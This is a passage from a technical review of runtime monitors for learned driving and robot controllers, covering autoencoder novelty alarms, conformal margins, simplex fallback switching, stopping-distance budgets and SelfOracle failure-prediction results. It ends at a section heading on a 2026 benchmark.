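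Some dangers produce ordinary motion, so a flow monitor would probably miss them. The misleading lines painted on the road in Cai and Koutsoukos's second experiment, for example, would move through the image exactly as the road surface does. Flow is also unreliable when visibility is close to zero, so Feng and colleagues return to pixel error for fog and darkness, correcting it for how much detail the image contains.

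### Tying the code to the predicted distance

Neither of these scores depends on the learned controller's output, so a tiny change to the image that makes the output badly wrong may leave the score unchanged. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) addresses this by merging the monitor with the network that estimates the distance to the car ahead, so that the two share their early layers. The model's prior over codes depends on the estimated distance instead of being the same for all images, and training pulls each image's code towards the region for that distance.

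Their test used the emergency-braking simulation from the earlier paper, with attacked images in place of rain. The attack shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction brings the distance estimate closer to 100 metres. When the stopped car is close, the code of the attacked image lands in the region for distant cars. The decoder draws a distant car, so the copy differs greatly from the image. A separate autoencoder might have copied the nearby car quite well, because the attack barely changes how the image looks.

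The monitor still uses the squared reconstruction error as its score and raises alarms using the martingale and running total over several copies of each frame. In one attacked episode, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 20 metres and the car crashed. With each of six settings, the monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal episodes and detected all 100 attacks. The average detection delay ranged from 1 to 9 frames, or 1.3 to 12 metres at the car's starting speed. Running times were almost the same as for the earlier monitor, so using 20 copies per frame was again too slow for the car's control cycle.

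These results are better than those for rain, but every attack targeted an estimate of 100 metres, which creates a large mismatch whenever the obstacle is near. An attack that added only 5 metres would be harder to detect and could still cause a collision. The paper also leaves a comparison with other detectors to future work, so we don't know how much of the success comes from the link with the distance estimate.

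This design gives up one advantage of a separate autoencoder, which is that developers can add it to any driving network without changing the network. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, partly restore this advantage by training the predictor first and keeping its weights fixed while the autoencoder learns. They mention that a vehicle of a size absent from training would still be difficult. A car half the normal size at 10 metres can look much like a normal car at 20. If the network estimates 20 metres, the code and the copy both match that estimate, and the error may stay low although the estimate is twice the true distance.

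### Predicting the violation itself

Lin and colleagues (2025) abandon novelty detection. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the cart's movements became very improbable compared with those in training, but the pole stayed up, so a novelty alarm would have interrupted the controller unnecessarily.

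Their monitor predicts whether the system will break a written safety rule. For a small simulated racing car in a corridor, the rule was to stay more than 0.3 metres from a set of points marking the walls. A network forecasts the car's next five states (position, speed and heading) from its last five. The monitor takes the smallest forecast distance to any wall point and subtracts 0.3 metres. The result, called the robustness value, is positive if the forecast satisfies the rule.

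Forecasts can be too optimistic, so the monitor also subtracts a margin based on its past errors and raises the alarm if the result, the predicted lower limit, is negative. With a margin of 0.25 metres, the forecast of 0.2 metres would trigger the alarm. Adaptive conformal prediction updates the margin during the drive, aiming for the true value to fall below the lower limit in 10% of steps. Each time it does, the method reduces the error rate it allows by 0.0045, which tends to widen the margin. Otherwise, it raises the allowed rate by 0.0005, so the adjustments cancel out when the true value falls below the limit in one step out of ten.

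This balance gives a guarantee without any assumption about how unfamiliar the conditions are, whereas the conformal p-values of the autoencoder monitors require exchangeable data. With the paper's settings, the limit holds in at least a fraction 0.9 − 21/T of the steps in a drive of T steps, or about 80% for 200 steps and 89% for 2,100. The guarantee applies to the average over time, so the steps where the limit fails can all occur in the most dangerous places. The paper reports sudden drops in its measured rates at places that are hard to drive through, such as sharp corners.

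Because wide margins cause false alarms, Lin and colleagues also let the forecaster keep learning. The monitor saves stretches of driving that it forecast badly, groups similar ones and trains an additional forecaster on each group. It then uses the forecaster that best matches the current motion. They tested the method on the corridor car with either five of its 21 laser distance readings missing or noise added to all 21. They also tested it on a second simulated car, which was trained to race with one other vehicle on the track and tested with up to five.

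| Unfamiliar condition | Method | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct | Average warning (steps, maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five readings missing | Forecast only | 48% | 100% | 2.91 |
| | With adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 3.11 |
| | With margin and further learning | 94% | 76% | 4.75 |
| Noisy readings | Forecast only | 79% | 97% | 4.02 |
| | With adaptive margin | 96% | 61% | 4.80 |
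| | With margin and further learning | 98% | 79% | 4.89 |
| Five other vehicles | Forecast only | 82% | 71% | 4.16 |
| | With adaptive margin | 97% | 54% | 4.88 |
| | With margin and further learning | 98% | 59% | 4.93 |

When readings were missing, the monitor with only the guaranteed part still failed to predict 44% of violations. Further learning accounted for most of the improvement, and for this condition the researchers gave extra weight to drives that ended in a crash. That learning needs recordings from the same condition, so a car that loses five readings for the first time would have only the monitor that predicts 56% of violations. False alarms also remain common. Even in familiar conditions, only 56% of the adaptive monitor's alarms for the corridor car were correct.

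Unlike an autoencoder, which needs only ordinary images, this monitor needs a safety rule in mathematical form and, later, the actual outcome to correct its margin. Lin and colleagues also assume error-free knowledge of the map, the car's state and the position of every obstacle. Richter and Roy's robot, which had to drive towards corners it could not see around, had no such knowledge. On a real car, the obstacle positions would come from a perception system, which may itself be a neural network given unfamiliar images. If that system misses an obstacle, the forecast will omit it, and the monitor can predict that the car will be safe even when it is heading for a collision.

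## Handing control to the fallback

An alarm protects a robot only if another controller can take over in time. Lui Sha pioneered the standard design for this, the simplex architecture, as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues describe its three parts in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally drives the machine, a simpler controller can keep it safe, and a monitor switches between them. On a robot with a novelty trigger, these parts are the learned controller, the prior policy, and the autoencoder with its alarm rule.

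The safe controller only has to maintain or recover safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, so on a delivery robot it might do nothing but brake. A controller that simple is much easier to verify than a neural network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace verification in advance. In one of their case studies, F-16 aircraft provably avoid colliding with each other even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally output unsafe commands.

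### Recoverable states

A fallback controller that can only brake must take over while the robot still has room to stop. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use the term recoverable region for the states from which the safe controller can still guarantee safety. Their simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs up to 0.2 metres to stop. Safety margins add another 0.21 metres. Before each command from the neural network takes effect, the monitor simulates the next tenth of a second. If the command would leave the rover at top speed with an obstacle less than 0.41 metres away, the safe controller takes over.

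The monitor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes the set of states a vehicle could reach and switches controllers if this set overlaps an obstacle. The paper calls designing the switching logic the key challenge in a simplex system.

Unlike both of these rules, a novelty alarm depends on the image and not on the robot's speed or its distance from obstacles. It may therefore sound while the robot can still stop, or when it is too late to stop.

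This gap is serious because a robot that drives fast on learned predictions, like the 2015 car of Richter and colleagues, often does so by leaving the recoverable region. A strict simplex monitor with braking as its fallback would have intervened each time, leaving that car little faster than its baseline. A novelty trigger permits such driving wherever the images look familiar. If the robot then rounds a corner at speed and meets an unfamiliar scene, the prior policy may take over in a state from which it can't guarantee a stop. The robot won't necessarily crash, since the space ahead may be free, but the simplex guarantee no longer applies.

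### What the fallback may rely on

The fallback also must not depend on the perception that triggered it. If unfamiliar images have made the robot's obstacle detector unreliable, a fallback that uses that detector may brake too late or not at all.

Nesti and colleagues built a corridor rover whose monitor and safe controller use only lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances directly. In one test, they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor commanded a stop within one 100-millisecond sensor cycle. However, the learned controller used the camera only to recognise a marker at the end of the course. It also steered by lidar, so a faulty lidar would have affected both controllers.

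Cars can use lidar in a similar way. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) pairs a learned driving system with a geometric algorithm that separates obstacles from the ground. The researchers calculated how tall an obstacle must be to guarantee that the algorithm detects it at a given distance. They also ran the algorithm on 16 real driving scenes containing 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison confirmed that the algorithm had detected all but 163. The researchers inspected those by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to obstacles that the algorithm had split into pieces, so they counted no misses. However, all the scenes had clear weather. Fog shortens the range of lidar, so weather that sets off a camera alarm may also weaken the fallback.

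A fallback without lane information must brake for obstacles in the next lane. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) represent the software as a graph of dependencies between components. They prove that a fallback guarding against missed obstacles can safely use the learned system's lane detection if neither lane detection nor the learned obstacle detector depends on the other. The fallback may not use anything the obstacle detector depends on, because one fault could then disable both. With lane markings available, the car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

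This result doesn't carry over to a camera novelty alarm. The proof treats lane and obstacle detection as independent even when both use the same sensor data, and its guarantee covers only situations in which lane detection works. An unfamiliar image could easily cause errors in both at once. The paper's formulas show that, in that case, a fallback that uses lane markings is more likely to fail than one that ignores them. A prior policy that takes over because the camera image is unfamiliar should therefore not use any learned outputs computed from that image.

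### The time budget

Between the start of an unfamiliar condition and a complete stop, the robot travels

distance = v × (detection delay + switching time) + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed and a is its braking deceleration. This distance must be shorter than the clear distance ahead. The table works through two cases with assumed values. The detection delay of one second is about what Cai and Koutsoukos measured in their braking test.

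| | Indoor robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 m/s | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| Braking deceleration | 1 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Distance during detection (1 s) | 1.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Distance during switching (0.1 s) | 0.1 m | 2.5 m |
| Braking distance | 0.5 m | 52.1 m |
| Total | 1.6 m | 79.6 m |

The indoor robot usually has 1.6 metres free in a corridor, though perhaps not at a blind corner. Detection and switching delays account for more than two thirds of its stopping distance, so a faster alarm would help more than better brakes. For the car, braking accounts for about two thirds of the stopping distance.

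The 2022 paper by Bansal and colleagues uses the same calculation to find the highest safe speed for a clear distance D and a total delay L:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

The paper gives 75 metres as the range of one car-mounted lidar. With the table's braking and delays, a car that can confirm 75 metres of clear road should drive no faster than 24.1 metres per second, or 87 kilometres per hour. Without the one-second detection delay, the limit would be 106 kilometres per hour. If fog cut the range to 30 metres, the limit with the delay would fall to 49 kilometres per hour.

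These figures assume that the robot keeps a constant speed until it brakes, but the learned controller is still driving during the delay. In the 2015 simulation, the car responded to the wood by speeding up. If the indoor robot accelerated at 1 metre per second squared throughout the 1.1-second delay, it would reach 2.1 metres per second and need 3.9 metres to stop, more than twice the earlier distance.

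The safe-speed formula also requires the longest possible delay, not the average. Engineers can put an upper limit on computing time, but not on how long a novelty alarm takes to detect a problem. In *Perception Simplex*, the safety layer therefore limits the car's speed at all times and compares the two sets of detected obstacles whenever either changes, without waiting for evidence that the scene is unfamiliar. Its guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

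### Returning control

When the reconstruction error hovers around a single threshold, the robot may switch between controllers several times a second, which engineers call chattering. Chattering wastes time and can be dangerous, because two controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable when they alternate.

Hysteresis reduces chattering by using a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. The robot might switch to the prior policy when the error passes the 99th percentile of the calibration errors, and switch back only when it drops below the 90th. Nesti and colleagues used a wide gap for a neural network that balanced a pendulum upright. They calculated an index that is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the region from which the safe controller is guaranteed to recover. The safe controller took over at 1 and kept control until the index fell below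 0.1.

A minimum dwell time keeps the robot on one controller for a set period after a switch, such as ten seconds. On a robot with a novelty trigger, it should apply only to the prior policy, because a minimum period on the learned controller would force the robot to ignore a new alarm.

The original simplex design could not return control to the high-performance controller automatically, so a person had to re-enable it. Phan and colleagues propose two automatic rules. One simulates the neural network for a number of steps and returns control only if the network would not trigger another handover during those steps. The other, used on their rover, returns control once every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, about twice the distance at which the safe controller takes over when the rover is at top speed.

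They write that the choice of return rule doesn't affect safety. This is true of their rover because the monitor checks every command before it takes effect, so it would catch a premature return within one step. A novelty alarm, by contrast, has to detect the unfamiliar scene again. If detection takes one second, every premature return puts the learned controller in charge for another second in surroundings that it may not be able to handle. The simulation rule is also hard to apply to a robot that navigates by camera, because the robot would have to predict the images it was about to receive.

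Alarms that accumulate evidence can instead return control too late. In the earlier example of Cai and Koutsoukos's running total, an unfamiliar scene with p-values of 0.01 added 13 to the total per frame. After ten seconds at 20 frames a second, the total would be 2,600, and the alarm threshold is 156. Familiar frames with p-values of 0.5 would each reduce the total by 7.6, so it would take another 16 seconds to fall below the threshold. A designer can avoid this delay by capping the total, or by resetting it at the handover and using a separate test for the return.

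Retraining the neural network can make it safer to return control to it. While the safe controller drives, Phan and colleagues keep running the network in the background and penalise it for every command that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. After about 71,000 updates, the network would have triggered a handover in 8 of 1,000 test runs, down from 100. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. The method also needs a model of the rover's motion to predict what each rejected command would have done. A robot that navigates by camera could be retrained in a similar way, using the labels that Richter and Roy's system derived after slow, cautious driving.

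### The price of false alarms

While the fallback is in control, a false alarm leaves the robot about as safe as the cautious baseline, but it costs speed. If the learned controller is s times as fast as the fallback, and the fallback drives a fraction f of the distance, then

average speed = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

measured in multiples of the fallback's speed. Richter and Roy's robot drove 50% faster than its baseline in familiar surroundings, so s = 1.5.

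| Distance driven on the fallback | Average speed | Share of the speed gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 100% |
| 10% | 1.43 | 86% |
| 30% | 1.30 | 61% |
| 50% | 1.20 | 40% |
| 70% | 1.11 | 22% |

At 30%, the robot has lost 39% of the gain, because the slow stretches take a disproportionate amount of time. The calculation leaves out time spent braking and accelerating, so the real loss would be larger. Most of the safety case could still hold, but much of the reason for using a learned controller would be gone.

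A minimum dwell time makes each false alarm slow the robot for longer. Suppose the fallback drives at 1 metre per second and keeps control for at least ten seconds. If the alarm used Richter and Roy's 99th-percentile threshold on every frame, it would sound after five seconds of familiar driving on average. The robot would cover 7.5 metres on the learned controller, then 10 metres on the fallback, and average only 1.17 metres per second. With one false alarm an hour, the same dwell time would delay the robot by only about three seconds in that hour.

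The time lost to a false alarm also depends on what the fallback does. Nesti and colleagues' rover stopped when an obstacle came too close and waited until a human operator acknowledged the alarm. If an operator took two minutes to respond, a false alarm after every five minutes of driving would reduce the average speed to 1.07 times the baseline. The fallback in Phan and colleagues' simulation stopped the rover, turned it in a random safe direction and drove on until the return rule was satisfied. In the 456 runs where it took over, it was in control for an average of about 16 seconds, while runs under the network alone lasted about 14 seconds on average.

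### Responses other than slowing down

Slowing down doesn't help a robot that is stuck in a cluttered corner or has a person right in front of it. *InFeR* (October 2025) describes a four-legged robot that backs up, turns away from whatever looks unfamiliar, and asks for help if neither works.

Its novelty score is the KL divergence of the driving network's own latent code from a standard Gaussian, not reconstruction error. The researchers retrained the network to keep that code close to the Gaussian on ordinary images. A conformal method sets the threshold from drives kept out of training. The system then traces the score back through the network to make a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to it. If one side of the image looks unfamiliar, the robot rotates toward the other. Otherwise it backtracks by replaying its recent actions in reverse. After a set number of failed attempts,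 it stops and calls a person.

The researchers ran 20 trials for each type of failure and compared the system with a version that ignored the heatmap and chose its recovery actions at random. The table gives the results for one of the two driving networks they tested.

| Failure | Correct response | Handled with heatmap | Handled with random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images go black | Ask for help | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
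| Dead end | Ask for help | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Cluttered spot with a way out | Find the way out | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | Move away and continue | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Detection failed in only two of the 80 trials, both with moving obstacles. In the last three rows of the table, the heatmap raised the success rate from 37 in 60 to 51 in 60, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The robot also completed a 300-metre route through a building and a park without human intervention. But every trial in the table included a failure, so the results don't show how often the robot would back away from something harmless.

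The recovery also breaks the simplex rule about independent perception, because the heatmap comes from the same network that has just received an unfamiliar image. This caused some of the failures in cluttered spots, where misleading heatmap areas steered the robot back into the trap. Backtracking needs no perception, but the robot's cameras cover only 140 degrees, so it can't watch the obstacle in front and check behind itself at the same time.

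A planner can also try to keep the robot out of unfamiliar situations in the first place. The August 2025 paper *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* does this with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot takes a given action. The planner samples many sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the state after each action as a compressed description of the image. A VAE trained on the same data then tries to reconstruct each predicted state. The cost of a sequence is

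cost = distance between the final state and the goal + w × sum of the reconstruction errors

where w sets the weight of novelty. The planner keeps the cheapest sequences, samples new ones similar to them and repeats the process. Novelty is a soft constraint here, so the planner will still choose an unfamiliar route if it leads close enough to the goal.

The tests used a simulated robot arm, not a navigation robot. The arm pushed a pile of small particles, pushed a rope, and picked up and placed a cloth. The score was the distance between the final arrangement and the desired one, averaged over five scenes per task.

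| Task | Without novelty cost | With novelty cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.362 | 7% |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 27% |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 5.372 | 42% |

These figures use the best of four weights for each task, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would with a weight chosen in advance. With the smallest weight, the result for particles was 0.422, worse than with no novelty cost. The cloth results went up and down as the weight increased, so five scenes are probably too few to measure the effect precisely.

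This kind of planning would help a navigation robot most when a familiar route exists. A robot that has to cross an unfamiliar wood to reach its goal would still need an alarm and a fallback. The VAE also scores only the states that the world model predicts. A world model trained only in corridors might predict another corridor behind a closed door, and the VAE would give that prediction a low error whatever was really there.

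## Alarms on harmless changes

A calibrated false-alarm rate applies only in familiar surroundings. In a corridor with new wallpaper, a robot may therefore use its prior policy for the whole trip, even though its learned controller would have steered just as well.

### Why harmless changes produce large errors

Fine, high-contrast detail has a large effect on squared error. Suppose part of an image shows narrow stripes, alternately c brighter and c darker than medium grey. If the latent code cannot store the stripes, the autoencoder reconstructs them as plain medium grey. Every pixel in that part is then wrong by c, so its mean squared error is c², and doubling the contrast quadruples the error.

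Training favours the grey copy unless the autoencoder can place the stripes correctly more than three times in four. If it draws sharp stripes but shifts them by one stripe width, every pixel is wrong by 2c and the error is 4c². An autoencoder that placed sharp stripes correctly half of the time would average 2c², twice the error of plain grey. Leaves and gravel are harder to place than stripes, so an autoencoder tends to blur them.

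A plastered wall might have a contrast c of 0.02, and a sunlit hedge 0.3. If the autoencoder blurs both, a hedge that fills 5% of the image adds about twelve times as much to the error as a wall that fills the other 95%.

This detail may be irrelevant to the learned controller. Chen and colleagues give the shape of clouds and the colour of shop signs as examples of features that shouldn't affect steering. The speed-limit sign that raised the novelty score in Cai and Koutsoukos's braking test was a similar case.

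Training the robot among hedges would stop these alarms, but partly by raising the threshold for every other scene.

Brightness changes cause large errors because they affect every pixel at once. Slightly brighter lights in a corridor can therefore add more to the error than a small obstacle on the floor.

Chen and colleagues show that squared error can also be nearly the same for a mild change and a more harmful one. They brightened a road image and, separately, added random noise to it. The mean squared difference from the original was 90.6 for the brightened image and 91.7 for the noisy one. Image networks of the kind used for driving are generally less affected by a change in brightness than by noise, so the noisy image probably posed the greater risk.

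Training can widen the gap between the changes a driving network can handle and those the autoencoder accepts as familiar. Developers often train driving networks on altered copies of their images, so that the network learns to ignore shadows and changes in brightness. Stocco and colleagues did this with 60% of their images, for both the driving networks and the autoencoders. If they had altered only the driving networks' images, the autoencoders might have raised alarms at lighting that the driving networks had learned to handle.

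### Telling datasets apart and predicting failures

Whether an alarm on a harmless change counts as a mistake depends on the test. Many papers test whether a detector can tell two collections of images apart. Chen and colleagues, for example, compared city streets with an indoor track. Their own detector flagged all 500 track images, but they did not check whether the steering network would have failed on the track.

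A test of failure prediction compares runs in which the robot fails with runs in which it doesn't. A detector can separate two weather conditions perfectly and still do badly on this test. Suppose it flags all of 100 runs in rain and none of 100 runs in sunshine. If the car crashed in only ten of the rainy runs, 90 of the 100 alarms came in runs without a crash, and the alarms didn't distinguish those runs from the ten with crashes.

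For predicting failures, the usual measures are:

- precision = alarms followed by a failure ÷ all alarms
- recall = failures preceded by an alarm ÷ all failures
- false-alarm rate = safe runs with an alarm ÷ all safe runs

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. In the rain example, the AUC for telling rain from sunshine is 1, but the AUC for telling crashes from safe runs in the rain could be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

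Precision also depends on how common failures are. If a share π of all runs end in failure, then

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π))

The same detector therefore has a much lower precision in everyday driving than in a test full of crashes.

### Lines painted on the road

These measures can be calculated for crashes from an experiment by Cai and Koutsoukos. They simulated a car controlled by a network that turned camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking, which it had learned from 14 hours of human driving. The researchers painted two black lines on the road to make the car leave its route, and varied their position and angle over 105 runs around a right-hand corner.

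The detectors were trained on a small set of 633 images without painted lines, 127 of which were used for calibration. The images showed right turns, left turns and straight driving at noon, under clear or cloudy skies.

| | Crash | No crash |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 69 | 36 |
| No alarm | 0 | 0 |

Recall was 100% and precision was 69/105, or 66%. If every alarm without a crash counts as false, the false-alarm rate was also 100%, so an alarm that sounded on every run would have had the same scores.

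The 66% precision therefore comes from the choice of attacks, not from the detector. If the lines had been less effective and only ten runs had ended in a crash, the same alarms would have had a precision of 10%. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether a detector could tell harmful lines from harmless ones using only the images. Their detectors' scores might have been higher in the runs that crashed, but the paper doesn't compare those runs with the others. In the one run it describes in detail, which ended in a crash, the p-values were almost 0. If they were that low in every run, the scores would have had little room to differ.

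The paper also reports no test runs for this experiment on an unpainted road, or on one with ordinary marks such as tyre tracks and repaired tarmac. The detectors were trained on images from only two kinds of weather, so they might have raised an alarm on those roads as well. The paper doesn't give a detection delay for the painted lines either, so we don't know how much time the car would have had to brake.

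Even so, the 36 alarms without a crash weren't necessarily mistakes. The attacks were designed to cause traffic violations, and a car that narrowly missed a wall counts here as a run without a crash. Handing over control is worthwhile if

probability of a crash × cost of a crash > cost of a handover

At a crash probability of 66%, almost any fallback would be justified. If a needless stop is a thousandth as bad as a crash, stopping is justified when the probability of a crash is above 0.1%. An alarm about new wallpaper is harder to justify, because a crash may be no more likely than it was in the old corridor.

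### SelfOracle: predicting crashes from reconstruction error

Stocco and colleagues tested directly whether reconstruction error predicts failures. Their tool, SelfOracle, monitors images from the centre camera of a simulated car and is designed to warn of collisions and driving off the road.

SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a gamma distribution to the errors on normal driving images. This distribution has no negative values and a longer right tail than a bell curve. Stocco and colleagues chose it because a sum of squared pixel differences roughly follows it if each difference is normally distributed. For one VAE, the fitted shape was 15 and the rate was 392, which gives a mean error of about 0.038. The threshold is the error that only a chosen share of the fitted distribution exceeds, and that share is the false-alarm rate. With these parameters, the threshold is about 0.056 for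 a 5% rate and 0.065 for 1%.

While the car is driving, SelfOracle averages the most recent errors and compares the average with the threshold. This keeps a single odd frame from causing an alarm.

The researchers tested three driving networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, on three tracks at up to 30 miles per hour. Each network drove two laps of each track in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. The conditions were sunshine, as in the training images; a day–night cycle; and rain, snow and fog, each with and without that cycle. The effects grew and faded over 60 seconds, so conditions ranged from drizzle to heavy rain at night.

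They then divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. To count as a correct prediction, an alarm had to fall in a window that ended 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before a failure. A car at 30 miles per hour that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 2.2 seconds to stop, so four seconds would be enough warning. But no fallback took over in these tests, so they don't show how many crashes one would have prevented.

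The table gives the results in the unfamiliar conditions with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The last column is the false-alarm rate measured in sunshine. The LSTM network predicts each frame from the ones before it. DeepRoad, an earlier method that the researchers rebuilt for comparison, measures how far an image's features are from those of familiar images.

| Detector | Failures predicted | Precision | AUC | False-alarm rate in sunshine |
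|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 405 of 526 (77%) | 28% | 0.924 | 4.6% |
| Simple autoencoder | 381 of 526 (72%) | 30% | 0.907 | 5.2% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 19 of 526 (4%) | 19% | 0.864 | 2.2% |
| LSTM | 50 of 513 (10%) | 31% | 0.915 | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 172 of 526 (33%) | 12% | 0.799 | 5.4% |

The VAE's error clearly predicts failures better than chance. Its alarms had a precision of 28%, while random alarms would have had a precision of about 6%, since only about one window in 17 preceded a failure. But the VAE also raised 1,027 false alarms, about five for every two correct ones. This count excludes repeated alarms straight after a false one, because the fallback would already have taken over.

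With the stricter 1% threshold, the VAE predicted 294 failures (56%) and raised 619 false alarms. Precision rose only to 32%. Many of the false alarms therefore came from windows in which reconstruction errors were well above the normal range but the car did not fail.

Some of these alarms may have been more useful than the scoring suggests. An alarm ten seconds before a crash counted as false because it came too early. An alarm in heavy rain that the car barely survived also counted as false. By contrast, an alarm two seconds before a crash counted as a miss.

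A high AUC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either. The LSTM ranked windows almost as well as the VAE, but its threshold was so high relative to its errors in bad weather that it predicted only a tenth of the failures. AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a robot has to use one. The designers had only data from normal driving to set it.

False alarms would be frequent even in sunshine. At the measured rate of 4.6% of three-second windows, there would be roughly one a minute, and at the 0.2% measured with the stricter setting, about one every 25 minutes. (The paper's introduction pairs the 77% detection rate with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its results give 4.6% at that setting.) Stocco and colleagues consider the measured rates close enough to the intended 5% and 1% to support the gamma curve. However, the curve describes single frames, while the measured rates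 are for windows of smoothed errors, so the comparison doesn't directly test the fit.

In everyday driving, precision would be much lower than 28%. If one window in a thousand preceded a failure, and the detector kept its recall of 77% and its sunshine false-alarm rate of 4.6%, only 1.6% of its alarms would come before a failure.

The results for the separate driving networks show what happens when the same kind of monitor watches a better driver.

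| Driving network | Failures | Predicted by the VAE | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 196 | 149 (76%) | 304 | 33% |
| Epoch | 209 | 158 (76%) | 331 | 32% |
| Chauffeur | 121 | 98 (81%) | 392 | 20% |

The alarm was least precise with Chauffeur, the network that failed least often. The weather raised the reconstruction error in much the same way for all three cars, so a larger share of Chauffeur's alarms came while it was driving safely. A developer who improves the driving network but leaves the autoencoder unchanged can therefore expect a larger share of false alarms. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) criticises SelfOracle on related grounds, because SelfOracle is connected to the driving network only by having learned from the same images.

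The claim that SelfOracle can predict failures up to six seconds ahead also calls for some caution. Stocco and colleagues moved the scored window further back from the failure and found that the detectors did only slightly worse. They suggest this may be partly because the weather in the tests got worse gradually and continuously. The error may have been high because it had been raining hard for a while, not because the images showed any sign of the coming crash. There would be no such warning before a person stepped out from behind a parked car.

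### Retraining on frames that proved harmless

If the car drives well through frames that set off the alarm, a developer can add those frames to the autoencoder's training set. Stocco and Tonella (2020) tested this on SelfOracle's VAE in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*. The driving network stays as it is because retraining it would require the correct steering angle for each frame, while the autoencoder can be retrained on the frames alone.

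The method treats an alarm as probably false if a second measure indicates that the car is driving well. This measure is either the car's distance from the centre of the road, with a limit of 1.5 metres, or the driving network's uncertainty, estimated with dropout.

Stocco and Tonella ran DAVE-2 on one track at up to 15 miles per hour, first in sunshine and then in light rain. They added several copies of each wrongly flagged frame to the training set, retrained the VAE and drove the track again.

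| Condition | Frames wrongly flagged before | After | False-alarm rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 65 | 1 | 5.12% | 0.09% |
| Light rain | 143 | 13 | 13.48% | 1.05% |

The uncertainty measure identified 64 of the 65 false alarms in sunshine and 134 of the 143 in rain. Distance from the centre identified fewer than half in each case. But estimating uncertainty took so much computation that the driving got worse at speeds above 15 miles per hour. Distance from the centre takes less computation, but it requires knowing the path the car should follow.

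The result in sunshine also suggests that false alarms can have causes other than unfamiliar surroundings. The sunny frames came from the same track and weather as the training images, so the VAE should have reconstructed them well. Stocco and Tonella attribute the failure to an unbalanced training set. A few laps might yield thousands of frames of open road but only a few dozen of a bridge, so learning to reconstruct the bridge would barely lower the average error that the network is trained to minimise.

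There is very little evidence that the retrained alarm still detects danger. DAVE-2 failed only twice in the light rain and never in the sunshine. The VAE caught both failures before and after retraining, but a detector that catches only a quarter of failures would still catch both about 6% of the time. The researchers also kept the old threshold when they counted alarms after retraining. If retraining lowered the reconstruction errors on all images, including dangerous ones, that threshold would produce fewer correct alarms as well as fewer false ones.

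Stocco and Tonella also warn that if the car happens to drive acceptably through a scene that should cause an alarm, the method adds the scene to the training set, and the monitor may become less sensitive to similar dangers. The uncertainty measure doesn't rule this out, since a network can be confident and wrong. Good driving at 15 miles per hour also doesn't show that the car could take the same bend at 30.

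Richter and Roy's robot retrained its collision predictor along with its autoencoder. Stocco and Tonella's method makes the alarm less sensitive without making the controller more capable. This is reasonable if the controller was already coping, so the method depends on how well the second measure can show that it was.

Copying frames can also make the training set very large when there are many false alarms. *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) therefore proposes multiplying each frame's error during retraining by a weight based on how badly the old autoencoder reconstructed it. If the weight equals the old error, a frame with an error of 0.08 counts four times as much as one with an error of 0.02. The paper reports that this greatly reduces false alarms and that the system can still predict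 failures several seconds ahead. The weighting is risky because a hazardous scene that gets into the training set will probably have a large error, so retraining will put extra weight on reconstructing it.

A developer could keep a set of recordings that end in failure, never use them for training, and check after each update that the alarm still sounds on them. This test would reveal a loss of sensitivity to the dangers in the recordings, but not to other dangers. Stocco and Tonella also list retesting the updated monitor among the problems that an adaptive system has to solve.

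### A 2026 benchmark and its labels

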